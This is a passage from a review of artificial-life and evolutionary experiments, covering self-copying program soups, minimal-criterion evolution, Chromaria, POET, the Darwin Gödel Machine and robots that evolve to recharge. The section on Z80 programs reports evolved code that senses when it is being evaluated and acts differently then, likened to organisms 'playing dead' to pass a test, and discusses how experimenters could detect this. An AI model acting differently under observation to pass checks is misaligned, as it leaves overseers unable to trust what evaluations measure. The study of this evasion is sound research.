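Copying also allows protective traits to accumulate. In one run that the 2024 team traced byte by byte, the first self-copier appeared at epoch 2,355 but could not tolerate zeros, the value that ends a BFF loop. After a period of "zero-poisoning", a new family of self-copiers took over. In another experiment, programs in a version of Forth shared one long memory, and execution started at random addresses. Starting partway through a self-copier usually caused an error. The successful programs had long stretches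 of useless code before their copying loops, which probably made these errors less likely but also slowed copying.

### Programs that have to copy themselves and do sums

The BFF soup rewards only copying. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added the task of computing polynomials. They used 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor found in many early home computers. The programs occupy 32 separate grids, or niches, each with its own polynomial, such as 2*n* or *n*² + *n*. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so most of these polynomials take several instructions to compute.

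Before a program can interact, the simulator runs it alone on three inputs between 0 and 15. If all three answers are right, the program's chance of interacting is 1, less a penalty for the number of steps it took. Otherwise the chance is 0.3. If the program interacts, the simulator joins it to a partner and runs the pair as in BFF. The partner is usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it comes from anywhere in the population. Right answers make a program more likely to run first, with a partner to write over, but they don't copy the program. They also don't protect it when a neighbour runs first, because the simulator checks only the program whose turn it is.

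Copying and problem-solving arose together from random bytes. In 2,000 runs of a million epochs each, most runs solved the 18 linear tasks, about 50 to 60 per cent solved a given quadratic, and 4 to 7 per cent solved a given cubic. When the simulator did the copying, the figures rose to over 96 per cent for quadratics and 21 to 31 per cent for cubics. A program that carries its own copying code has less room for arithmetic and copies itself less reliably than the simulator does.

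The tasks also affected how programs copied themselves. The first successful type filled the whole program with a two-byte pattern repeated 16 times, so the number of solved tasks fell as it spread. A later type used the Z80's block-copy instruction, LDIR, and needed only a few bytes. It tolerated mutation better and eventually took over even without tasks. It took over sooner with them, even though removing the tasks let every program interact at the full rate, which might have been expected to speed things up. When the team disabled LDIR and two related instructions, programs evolved a longer copying loop instead. That loop took over consistently only when there were tasks. Without them, the change was still incomplete after 10 million epochs.

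Solving harder tasks depended on contact between niches. Programs in completely isolated niches solved nothing harder than linear polynomials. When the team gave the whole population a single task, programs solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even with partial credit for nearly right answers. At a 5 per cent mixing rate, programs that had solved an easier polynomial spread into other niches and gave rise to solutions there. Programs were less likely to solve the harder tasks when mixing occurred half the time.

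### Halting while the simulator counts

The penalty for slow programs produced a behaviour that resembles Ofria's organisms playing dead. A program that passes the check interacts with probability 1 − *C* × *k*/512, where *k* is the average number of steps it took, 512 is the step limit and *C* sets the size of the penalty. When *C* is 0.3, a program that runs to the limit has a 0.7 chance of interacting, while one that halts after 26 steps has a chance of about 0.98. When *C* is 0.7, a program that never halts has a chance of 0.3, the same as one that gets the answers wrong.

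Programs commonly evolved to halt once they had the answer. Across 800 runs with eight different penalties, programs took fewer steps under larger penalties (a rank correlation of −0.61) and solved tasks about as often as before. In a minority of runs, some programs halted during the check but not during an interaction. They halted only if a storage location called register D was not zero, and D holds the input during the check but zero during an interaction. This behavior was more common under larger penalties, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

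Other programs used the same cue to skip copying during the check. The simulator gives a program blank memory in place of a partner and discards that memory afterwards, so a copy made there has no descendants. Copying takes 32 to 46 steps, and with *C* at 0.3, skipping it raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points. In two of the programs that Cicala and colleagues printed, the processor reads two bytes as part of a memory address when D is not zero. When D is zero, the program jumps back into the middle of that instruction, and the processor reads the same two bytes as a copy instruction.

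Skipping a useless copy seems efficient, because the program does solve the polynomial in the number of steps the simulator counts. Ofria's organisms, by contrast, passed because the test misrepresented how fast they copied themselves elsewhere.

But these programs save steps only in the check, where steps count against them. The team classified a program as halting conditionally only if it halted in the check and then ran for the full 512 steps under the conditions of an interaction. An estimate of such a program's total processor time based on the check would therefore be far too low.

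Whether this is evasion depends on what the check is meant to measure, and an experimenter could test for it by measuring the same thing outside the check. If the aim is to measure how many steps it takes to solve the polynomial, the experimenter could put an ordinary input in D during an interaction and count the steps. A program that relies on D should take about as many steps as it did during the check, which would mean the check was accurate. If the aim is to limit running time in general, counting steps during ordinary interactions would show how running time there differs from running time during the check.

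Another test would be to let copies made during the check survive. If programs skip copying during the check only because it wastes effort, selection should restore it once the benefit of a copy exceeds the small penalty. If the simulator instead deleted every program that copied itself during the check, skipping would hide the behavior the rule was meant to catch, even though the code could be identical. Under the present rules, skipping is better described as saving effort, but the programs have already evolved the ability to behave differently under observation and could use it if the rules changed.

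The ability is crude, since about one check in five includes the input 0, and on that input a program that relies on D behaves as it would in an interaction. If the simulator started putting nonzero numbers in D during interactions, a program that copies only when D is zero would stop reproducing.

### Cells with a fixed lifespan

In these soups, a program usually disappears because another program overwrites it. Jain, Reimers and Nichele (2026), in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, studied the effect of scheduled death as well. Each living cell in their grid has a tiny neural network with 44 adjustable numbers, which computes the cell's next state from its surroundings. Copying is built into the rules, and at random intervals the system replaces a cell's network with a slightly altered copy of a living neighbour's. A cell dies if its network's output falls below a threshold and,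 in some configurations, when it reaches a limit of four or eight generations.

Without a budget, the grid filled up and settled into stable colonies. Few cells died, so few new networks formed. With a budget, cells kept dying and neighbours' descendants kept replacing them, which left some space empty and could preserve more variety. Of 24 configurations tested over 1,000 generations, 20 kept a living population throughout, and the other four died out within the first few tens of generations. Populations could survive either the four-generation budget or a 50 per cent chance per generation of replacing a cell's network, but all four failed configurations combined the two, so a network that worked rarely lasted long enough to spread.

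Every cell in a configuration has the same budget, and a network cannot extend it, whereas a program in Tierra can delay the reaper by performing well. Death from running out of budget therefore causes turnover without favouring networks that avoid it. Networks differ only in whether their output keeps the cell above the threshold, so Jain and colleagues describe the changes they saw as drift among viable networks, not adaptation.

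## Survival as the only criterion: evolution without a score

Tierra had no score, and it produced parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters that Ray had not planned. Some researchers think that requiring organisms only to survive and reproduce generally leads to more invention than a target score does. A score ranks every candidate by how well it does one thing, whereas organisms can reproduce in countless ways, and ones as different as tapeworms and oaks both succeed.

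One argument for evolution without a score is that scores can mislead. Suppose an experimenter breeds robots to find their way out of a maze and scores each one by how close to the exit it stops. If a dead end runs right beside the exit, robots that drive into it score highly and become the parents of the next generation. Robots on the true route, which at first leads away from the exit, score lower and die out. Lehman and Stanley (2011) instead ignored the exit and bred from the robots whose behaviour differed most from that of earlier robots, a method called novelty search. In their maze and two-legged walking tasks, it did better than breeding for the objective.

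Novelty search involves no survival pressure, but it works badly where there are endless useless ways to be different. If robots can leave the maze, they can go on finding new places outside it forever. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) describe a remedy that Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2010, which was to let individuals reproduce only if they met a minimal criterion, with no extra reward for exceeding it. A robot's novelty counted only if the robot stayed inside the maze. Soros and colleagues argue that natural evolution also has a minimal criterion, which is to live long enough to make a rough copy of oneself.

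### Mazes and solvers that depend on each other

Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, dropped the measurement of novelty as well. Their algorithm evolves a population of mazes alongside a population of neural networks that steer through them, and each population sets the condition for the other:

1. The run starts with mazes and solvers that already pass, since otherwise nothing could reproduce.
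2. The algorithm copies members of each population with small random changes.
3. It keeps a new solver if the solver gets through at least one of the current mazes.
4. It keeps a new maze if at least one current solver gets through it.
5. It discards the rest and repeats from step 2.

A solver that gets through ten mazes has no advantage over a solver that gets through one. A maze that nobody solves has no offspring, but mazes can become slightly more complicated as long as some solver can still get through them. Each new maze gives later solvers another way to qualify for reproduction. In a single run, Brant and Stanley evolved a wide variety of increasingly complex mazes and of successful routes through them. Later versions let the mazes grow without limit, and one evolved robot bodies together with their controllers.

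Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that a criterion this lenient has drawbacks. Once a solver gets through a maze, nothing favours getting through it more skilfully. The algorithm also deletes any maze that is slightly too hard for every current solver, even if one of them could learn it with practice, so the mazes become harder only by drift.

POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It keeps a new course if some walker seems likely to master it after training, trains a walker on each course, and regularly tries walkers on courses where they did not train. It scores walkers on each course but has no single score for the whole run. Its walkers got over courses that they could not learn from scratch, or even through a series of gradually harder courses that led straight to the target. The transfers between courses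 were essential to this result.

### Chromaria

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, asked what a world needs if its evolution is to keep producing new things. They proposed four conditions, which they thought necessary but perhaps not sufficient:

- Individuals must pass a minimal criterion before they can reproduce, and passing must not be trivial, even for the first individual.
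- New individuals create new ways of passing, as trees did for giraffes.
- Individuals decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.
- The way the system encodes bodies and behaviour puts no ceiling on their complexity.

Chromaria, a simulated world built to test such conditions, is flat and white with a coloured border. Its creatures, called Chromarians, are coloured shapes that start at the centre. Each has a neural network that steers it using a view of the nearby ground. A Chromarian has 200 time steps and one chance to plant itself. When it tries, the simulator sorts the pixels of its body and of the ground it senses into eight colours and compares the proportions. If they differ by no more than 12.5 per cent, the Chromarian has planted and will eventually have offspring; otherwise, the simulator removes it. Planting near the starting point doesn't count, so a Chromarian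 has to travel.

Chromarians that plant successfully join a queue of up to 100 parents and take turns to reproduce, so they don't compete over who breeds. Their bodies stay on the ground for the rest of the run. At first the border is the only suitable place to plant, but Chromarians born later can also plant on earlier bodies if the colours match.

This criterion has very little to do with staying alive. A Chromarian has no enemies, needs no food, and never moves again once it meets the criterion. Soros and Stanley kept nature's threshold for reproducing but left out the danger, so Chromaria is useful for studying the threshold's effect by itself.

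Soros and Stanley's first experiment tested whether individuals have to create opportunities for one another. In half of the 20 runs, Chromarians could not sense one another's bodies, so no new planting ground could appear. After 50,000 reproductions, every normal run had spread into new areas and colours, and none of the restricted runs had. Soros and Stanley also measured how much the Chromarians' positions varied along their paths. In a world with a cyan and blue border, the average variance was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in restricted runs. In a world with a magenta and blue border, the averages were 1,579 and 625, respectively.

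The result was almost inevitable, because the restriction made most of the world unusable. A measure based on position would show less variety even if the Chromarians' behaviour were just as complex. The experiment shows that a fixed set of opportunities runs out, but it is too short to show that a growing set keeps evolution going indefinitely.

Soros and colleagues then varied the criterion. They did 50 runs, each of which lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. Twenty used the original threshold, an 87.5 per cent colour match. Ten used a stricter threshold of 95 per cent, and ten used a looser one of 75 per cent. In the remaining ten, every Chromarian had offspring no matter what it did.

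Evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict and when there was none. Between these extremes, the population kept diversifying in an orderly way. Without a criterion, a Chromarian whose controller has stopped working has as many offspring as any other, so damage accumulates and nothing keeps colours and behaviour suited to the ground. Under a strict criterion, evolution can stagnate even when many individuals pass, because they converge on the few ways of passing that remain.

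### When new kinds stop appearing

In Tierra, a program meets the minimal criterion if it finishes copying itself before the reaper deletes it. Tierra runs eventually stop producing new kinds of program, as VENUS runs did, and most later worlds of this type also settled into a steady state. In *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, Turney (2018) therefore argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough for limited evolution but not for open-ended evolution.

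Programs in a digital world may keep changing after evolution has stopped producing innovations, so establishing that it has stopped takes some care. The best-known method uses activity statistics, which Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed in the 1990s. Each component, such as a distinct genotype, has a counter that goes up for every time step in which the component exists. Useful genotypes should last and build up high counts.

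Some genotypes last by luck, so the experenter also runs a "shadow" of the world, in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the original but the individuals that reproduce or die are picked at random. If hardly any genotype in the shadow reaches a count of 500, one that passes 500 in the original probably did so because of selection. The experimenter tracks how many genotypes exist at once (the diversity), how much activity they have built up on average, and how many new ones pass the threshold in each period. If new genotypes stop passing it, adaptation has stopped, even if the programs are still mutating. If new ones keep passing it while diversity or average activity keeps growing, the world's evolution counts as unbounded.

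By 2014, according to Soros and Stanley, only Geb, Alastair Channon's grid world of organisms with neural networks, had qualified as unbounded. But critics dispute the assumption that whatever lasts must be useful, because a useless stretch of code next to a useful one gets copied along with it and builds up the same count. It is also unclear whether unbounded adaptation in this sense involves any growth in complexity. *Enhanced POET* (2020) still described measuring unbounded innovation as a problem without a satisfying solution. There is good evidence that Tierra-like worlds stop producing anything new, but much weaker evidence that any particular world keeps doing so.

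### Why a bare survival criterion can favour simplicity

A program that only has to copy itself often does best by getting smaller. Suppose a Tierran program of 80 instructions gains an ability that takes another 20. It needs about 25 per cent more processor time for each copy, so it loses to the shorter program unless the ability brings in 25 per cent more copies. Tierra's ancestor evolved into shorter programs in this way when Ray's settings favoured them. Lehman and Stanley (2008) write more generally that selection may sometimes discourage increasing complexity.

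In principle, a program must be long enough to hold its copying code, since it can't reproduce without it. But Tierra's parasites were shorter than that, and programs eventually grew when Ray's settings did not penalise length. A survival criterion therefore favours the programs that reproduce most efficiently under the rules, which aren't always the simplest. In a uniform memory, they are often small.

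One response is to make the criterion harder. Avida does this in part by giving faster processors to organisms that perform logic tasks, though that brings back a score. Chromaria requires more than copying without ranking the organisms, but its results also show that evolution stops when the criterion is too hard. The experimenter has to find a workable level, and a level that suits the first organisms may be too easy for their descendants.

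Coevolution avoids this because the organisms themselves make the criterion harder to meet. In Polyworld, another early artificial world, creatures can kill one another for food, so surviving long enough to mate becomes harder as the others get better at fighting. In minimal criterion coevolution, which has no fighting, the mazes change along with the solvers. Coevolution doesn't guarantee endless novelty either, as Tierra's hosts and parasites showed.

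Changing the environment can also help, even when the change kills nearly everything. *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, describes experiments in which Joel Lehman and Risto Miikkulainen simulated mass extinctions. In the simplest experiment, each individual consisted of a position on a 401-by-401 grid and a probability that its offspring would move to a different cell. Without extinctions, the population spread until it filled the grid, and lineages with high and low probabilities of moving both persisted. In other runs, extinctions came every 2,500 generations on average and left only five survivors each time. After 15,000 generations, the survivors' offspring were about 50 per cent more likely to move than those of the population that had never had an extinction.

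The five were chosen at random, so no individual could do anything to save itself. But a frequently changing lineage spread over more of the empty grid, which made one of its members more likely to survive the next extinction. The same happened with simulated two-legged walkers, where a niche was a distinct place a walker could end up. Every extinction cut the population to five niches, but the population recovered more and more strongly and eventually filled more niches than one without extinctions. Mass extinctions can thus make evolution more inventive without favouring any behaviour that avoids death.

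### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A more recent system keeps a varied stock of designs but also relies heavily on a score. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. The system evolves coding agents, each of which consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model itself never changes. Each cycle works as follows:

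1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains one simple agent. An agent's chances rise with its benchmark score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If its code doesn't run, or if it can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
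4. Otherwise the new agent joins the archive permanently. Promising agents attempt more tasks, so that their scores become more accurate.

Step 3 is a minimal criterion, much like Tierra's, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce offspring. The score matters only in choosing parents among the agents that pass. Suppose an agent's chance of becoming a parent were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that solved 50 per cent of the tasks and had nine offspring would have a weight of 5, and a new agent with no offspring that solved 20 per cent would have a weight of 20. The actual system also gives every agent in the archive some chance of becoming a parent.

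A run of 80 cycles took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming problems in existing software projects. The first agent solved 20 per cent of the problems and the best evolved agent 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were practical. For example, agents gained tools for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing particular strings, and they began making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

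These improvements largely carried over to another model and another benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of SWE-bench and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, which it had never encountered, about twice the first agent's score.

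The archive made a clear difference. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working agent and built each new one from it, a bad change held back every later agent. With the archive, the line that led to the best agent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have cut that line off. Progress also slowed early when the original agent, rather than the evolved agents, wrote all the changes. But neither comparison removed the score, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an archive with only a pass-or-fail test would have done as well.

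Agents in the archive also face no threat. Once an agent is in, it stays, and nothing it does can make its place more or less secure. (A later section covers the dispute over what the system shows about risk.)

By 2026 there were several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) is. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still count as a good parent if its descendants do well. Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem, and the agents in Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems fully open-ended and reports gains across different fields, but gains on a set of tasks don't establish that a system will keep inventing.

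### Whether invention needs survival pressure

Survival pressure serves at least two functions in evolution. It removes designs that don't work and makes room for new ones. Neither requires organisms that struggle to stay alive. Chromaria removes failures with a colour test, and the Darwin Gödel Machine removes them by checking that an agent can still edit code. An archive on a disk has plenty of room, and where room is short, deleting individuals at random would free some.

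The more inventive systems all keep a varied stock of working designs, including some that are not the best so far, and have a supply of problems that some of those designs can nearly solve. When either is missing, progress tends to slow. A single score can eliminate designs that would have led to useful ones later, and a fixed world eventually runs out of new problems within reach. Diversity alone is not enough. Novelty search can keep producing designs that differ only in useless ways, and Chromaria falls into disorder if every organism reproduces. Some test of whether a design works seems necessary, but the test can be about almost anything.

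The best argument that survival pressure matters for invention is that natural evolution runs on survival and has produced far more than any of these systems. However, it has also had billions of years, enormous populations and a world that organisms constantly change for one another, so its success can't be credited to survival pressure alone. A direct comparison would keep the world and the threshold for reproducing the same, and vary only whether there are dangers that organisms could learn to avoid. None of these experiments made that comparison, and all of them are tiny compared with nature, so survival pressure may still matter on a larger scale.

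At the scale tested so far, though, evolution can produce new and useful programs without making them compete to survive, and so without selecting for ways of avoiding deletion.

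## Robots that must find energy to keep running

A mobile robot stops when its battery runs down, even without a reaper or culling rule. To keep running, it has to break off its work in time to reach a source of energy and recharge. Engineers can design a robot to do this, as the neurophysiologist Grey Walter did around 1950 with two small wheeled machines known as tortoises. According to the magazine Cabinet, the tortoises zigzagged to a charging station when their batteries were low, and people credited them with emotions such as fear and anger. Later researchers asked whether robots could learn or evolve such behaviour.

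### The Brussels robot ecosystem

Around 1990 the computer scientist Luc Steels and the Oxford animal behaviour researcher David McFarland rebuilt the tortoises in Brussels out of Lego and digital electronics. Steels explains in *Intelligence with Representation* that the new robots had no reason to leave the charging station, since a robot that stayed there could run forever. Steels and McFarland therefore added competitors, boxes containing lamps that drew on the same energy supply. A robot that stayed at the station now found less and less energy there. If it went out and pushed against a box, the lamp dimmed and more energy flowed to the station.

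The lamps gradually recovered, so the robots had to keep going back to them. Steels writes in *The origins of intelligence in artificial systems* that the experimenters also set the system up so that one robot could not survive alone. Constructor University's *The Robot Ecosystem* describes pushing the boxes as work "paid in energy". Nobody programmed the robots to attack the boxes. They steered towards a lamp's light, hit its box, backed off because of their obstacle avoidance, and repeated this until the light dimmed.

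Each robot also adjusted how much it worked. If its battery was full and the station had energy left, the robot worked slightly less in the next cycle. If the station ran out before the battery was full, the robot worked more. Two robots following this rule sometimes shared the work equally, but sometimes one ended up doing twice as much as the other. If robot A worked a little less, robot B found less energy and worked more. That left more energy for A, which then worked even less. The imbalance was limited because A would also have run out of energy if B had failed.

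The robots in this ecosystem ran on real batteries and stopped when the batteries ran out. But this was not permanent, since a person could recharge the battery and restart the same program. The robots in this experiment also had no offspring. They adapted by changing a setting while they ran, so the unequal division of work came from learning, not selection.

### The basic cycle and the energy budget

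In *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots* (1997), McFarland and Emmet Spier used the term "basic cycle" for the repeating pattern of working, finding fuel and refuelling. A robot is self-sufficient if it can keep repeating this cycle without help. Over a whole cycle, it must take in at least as much energy as it spends on working, travelling and searching, and its store must never run out before it reaches the next supply. A robot that takes in enough energy on average can still fail if one trip is too long.

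Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, simulated a robot whose figures make a convenient example. Its battery holds 2.8 amp-hours, or 10,080 amp-seconds. It uses 2 amps while driving and 4 amps while working, and charges at 2 amps. The trip between the charger and the work site takes about 85 seconds. The energy budget for one cycle is then:

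- **Travel:** each trip uses 85 × 2 = 170 amp-seconds, so the return journey uses 340.
- **Work:** the remaining 9,740 amp-seconds allow 9,740 / 4 = 2,435 seconds of work, or about 41 minutes.
- **Charging:** a full charge takes 10,080 / 2 = 5,040 seconds, or 84 minutes.

The robot must leave its task when 170 amp-seconds remain, which is 1.7 per cent of a full battery. In the simulation, travel time varied by up to 6 seconds, so a safety margin would add another 12 amp-seconds. Even with perfect timing, the robot would spend only about a third of its time working.

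A robot that works too long may still have some charge but not enough to get back. *Energetically autonomous robots* (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues, 2006), citing McFarland and Spier, describes this kind of failure as an "irrecoverable debt" in a vital resource. The robot can't recover alone. A person could easily recharge it, but not on Mars, where some rovers depend on solar panels and nobody is there to help. Other robots might also be able to restart one that has run out of energy. In May 2025 Mengyao Liu of KU Leuven presented CapBot, a battery-free platform for groups of robots that charge quickly and can share energy in the field (TU Darmstadt, *CapBot presented at ICRA 2025*, 2025).

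Deciding when to refuel is harder if a robot needs more than one resource. Wawerla and Vaughan report that McFarland and Spier showed a simple rule can manage two, based on how short the robot is of each and on the cues it can sense. They object that the rule responds only to the present and doesn't account for what the robot loses by switching between activities.

They also found that it can be rational for a robot not to return to recharge. Their robot earns a reward for each second of work, and the reward shrinks over time because its owner prefers to have the work done sooner. A robot that spends its last 170 amp-seconds on work can work for another 42.5 seconds and then stops for good. Suppose it always charges fully and the reward shrinks by 0.03 per cent per second, a rate they used in their simulations. The extra work adds about 1.2 per cent to its first-shift earnings, while returning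 for all later shifts adds about 11 per cent, so it should return. At 0.1 per cent per second, the extra work adds 0.4 per cent and all the later shifts add only 0.05 per cent, so it should work until its battery is empty.

Wawerla and Vaughan suggest that this could be the right choice in a rescue mission. They point out that a robot's owner wants the work done and doesn't care how long the robot lasts, which they consider a key difference between robots and animals. Survival is worthwhile for such a robot only while it helps with the task, as with Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

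### The Khepera robot that evolved to recharge

Floreano and Mondada (1996), in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, found that recharging can evolve even when the fitness function has no term for it. They used Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 55 millimetres across. In an earlier experiment, they had scored it on speed, driving straight and avoiding walls, and within 100 generations it evolved to drive smoothly round a corridor. They then removed the reward for driving straight and gave the robot a battery that could run out.

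The new arena measured 40 by 45 centimetres. A tower of small lamps, the only light in the room, stood in one corner. The charger was a black patch of floor beneath the tower, with a radius of about 8 centimetres. A neural network steered the robot using eight sensors for nearby objects, two for light, one for floor colour and one for battery level. The sensors fed five internal units, which also received their own previous activity, so the robot's response could depend on what had just happened. Two outputs set the wheel speeds. Evolution could change the network's 102 numerical settings but not its layout.

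The battery was simulated, and the robot's actual electricity came through a cable. The simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly whenever the robot was on the black patch. A network's turn in the robot ended when the battery ran out, or after 150 steps if it kept recharging. A real battery would have lasted about 40 minutes and taken 30 to charge, so the experiment would have needed about six years instead of ten days.

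At each step the network earned a score of

Φ = *V* × (1 − *i*)

where *V* is the average speed of the wheels and *i* is the reading of whichever proximity sensor was most active. Both range from 0 to 1, so the robot scored well by moving its wheels fast and keeping away from walls. It could do that by spinning in the middle of the arena. It earned nothing while on the black patch. The computer added up the scores for all the steps, divided by 150, and gave higher-scoring networks more offspring on average.

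Scores added up over a network's life, so recharging raised the total by letting the network run longer. Suppose that two networks score 0.6 per step when they are off the charging patch and nothing when they are on it. One never recharges, so it lasts 50 steps and gets 50 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.20. The other recharges in time and lasts all 150 steps, ten of them on the patch, so it gets 140 × 0.6 / 150 = 0.56. A network that stayed on the patch would also last 150 steps but would score 0. The best strategy was therefore to stay off the patch until the battery was nearly empty, then visit it briefly.

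Floreano and Mondada evolved neural networks for 240 generations of 100 networks each, testing them all in the same physical robot. The best network of the last generation steered the robot back to the charger when about a tenth of the charge was left, enough for about five more steps, and kept it there just long enough to turn round. When they started the robot from four places at equal distances from the charger, it avoided the charger if its battery was full and drove straight there if its battery was nearly empty.

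One of the five internal units seemed especially important. It was mostly quiet until the battery ran low, and then its activity rose until the robot reached the charger. Its activity also varied with the robot's position and direction, somewhat like a map of the arena. When the lamps were off and the battery ran low, the robot circled in the middle of the arena, probably looking for the light.

This is closer to a self-preservation goal than anything that evolved in Tierra, where a program could not detect that it was about to die. Khepera had a signal for how much battery it had left, and that signal changed its behaviour in many different positions. But the experimenters supplied the signal, as well as a light marking the charger and a sensor that recognised the charger's black floor. The robot's network apparently had no way to discover a different threat or remedy. If the black floor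 had started to drain the battery, the robot would probably have kept driving to it.

The behaviour was also fragile. From some starting positions, the robot missed the charger, usually by a few millimetres. The robots did not learn to recharge regularly when obstacles were present from the beginning. When Floreano and Mondada instead added obstacles after the robots had learned to find the charger, even the best networks reached it from very few starting positions, despite almost 1,000 hours of evolution. Floreano's later paper, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, reported that evolved populations re-adapted quickly to important changes. But this took further evolution and does not show that an individual robot could work out what had changed.

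Floreano and Mondada suggested repeating the experiment without a score and breeding from the networks that lasted longest. In this arena, a network could have survived by staying on the charger. The original score prevented this by rewarding movement away from the charger, and the lamps in Brussels had a similar effect.

Running out of energy did not harm the Khepera robot, because the next network took over the same body. The network that ran out lost the chance to earn more points, which reduced its expected number of offspring. But even a network that recharged perfectly had to stop after 150 steps, and a new generation replaced the whole population in any case.

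### Robots that pass on their code by meeting

In Floreano and Mondada's experiment, a workstation kept the scores and produced each generation. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2017), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, review a different approach, in which evolution runs continuously within a group of robots. One version, mEDEA, has no score at all. Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced it in 2010 in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*. Each robot carries a genome, a list of numbers that determines how its controller behaves, and repeats the following steps:

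1. It runs its genome for a fixed time and broadcasts it to any robot within range.
2. It stores the genomes that it receives from other robots.
3. When the time is up, it deletes its own genome, picks one of the stored ones at random and alters it slightly.
4. It empties the store and starts again with the new genome. If it received none, it stands still until another robot comes close enough to send it one.

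A robot cannot keep its own genome, so a genome lasts only through altered copies in other robots. Suppose each robot receives four genomes per generation and picks one at random. A genome that reaches eight robots will have two descendants on average, while one that reaches two robots will have half a descendant. Genomes that make their robots meet more robots therefore spread, although no robot compares genomes. In effect, the minimal criterion is to reach another robot and be picked. If every robot received genomes from every other, all genomes would have the same chance and this pressure would disappear.

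When robots also need energy, they must balance finding enough of it to keep running with meeting other robots, because a genome spreads only through those meetings. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. For the first 75 generations, the robots needed no food. After that, each robot used 400 units of energy per generation, the most it could store, and gained 100 from each food item, so it had to find about four items per generation to break even.

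The arena could not feed all 100 robots. Its 2,000 food items took longer to grow back when more robots were active. With all 100 active, an item took ten generations to return, so the arena could supply only about 200 items per generation, half of what the robots needed. By the same calculation, it could support at most 79 robots, even if they shared the food perfectly.

The number of active robots dropped after the change, but soon recovered as the few genomes that could cope spread to idle robots. In 100 runs, only three populations died out. The robots' average energy intake settled at roughly what they spent. They began to travel long distances, which stopped them from getting stuck where the food had run out. They also sometimes drove towards food they had detected. When their energy was low, they tended to favour areas with few obstacles.

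Improvement in a population is harder to show without a score, so the team took genomes from ten different generations, put each one into ten robots, and let them spread for 100 generations without mutation. Across more than 1,000 such contests, later genomes generally took over more robots than early ones. This is good evidence that the genomes had adapted and that the robots were not staying active just by luck.

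Running out of energy was simulated here too. A robot with no energy stopped and lost its genome, but at the end of the generation the simulator gave it enough energy to start again, and it could then receive a new genome from a neighbour. The lost genome could survive only through a close relative running on another robot.

In another simulation, robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that supplied no energy and had no other direct effect. In a sample of runs with different population sizes and broadcasting ranges, 59 per cent of the populations came to gather at the sun, 8 per cent gathered on the opposite side, and 20 per cent died out. The sun was useful as a meeting place where genomes could spread, though an observer might think the robots there were recharging, as Walter's tortoises did at their light.

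The team also tried the sun experiment with up to 20 real robots, called e-pucks, in an arena of 280 by 230 centimetres. Because the group was so small, they had any robot that stayed idle for five generations give itself a random genome, which prevented the whole population from dying out. Robots did this mostly in the early generations. With a broadcasting range of 10 centimetres, at most 17 of 20 robots were active at once, but with a range of 20 centimetres, all of them often were.

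The team analysed one run with 19 robots in detail. Most of the robots were active at first, but after about 400 seconds only eight were. Later all 19 were active, most of them near the sun. When a person moved the sun to the other end of the arena, the number of active robots dropped to 14 and then recovered to 18. The seven other runs with similar settings gave comparable results, though the robots sometimes lost their shared behaviour for a while.

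The physical robots had no food to find and did not recharge themselves. They ran on real batteries, but a robot became inactive under mEDEA when it had no genome. These trials therefore show that the method works in real machines, but not that real robots evolved to manage their energy. Hart, Steyven and Paechter later brought back a score in a variant described in *Improving Survivability in Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms through Explicit Relative Fitness*, which added an explicit comparison of fitness to help keep a stable number of robots working.

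### SlugBot and the EcoBots

All these robots depended on a charger or on simulated food. A robot that works outdoors without sunlight would have to find fuel, and researchers at the University of the West of England in Bristol tried to build one, SlugBot, that could run on slugs. Their paper *Towards True Robot Autonomy* describes how the robot would catch slugs and take them to a separate digester, where they would ferment and produce gas. A fuel cell would turn the gas into electricity, which the robot could collect when its power ran low.

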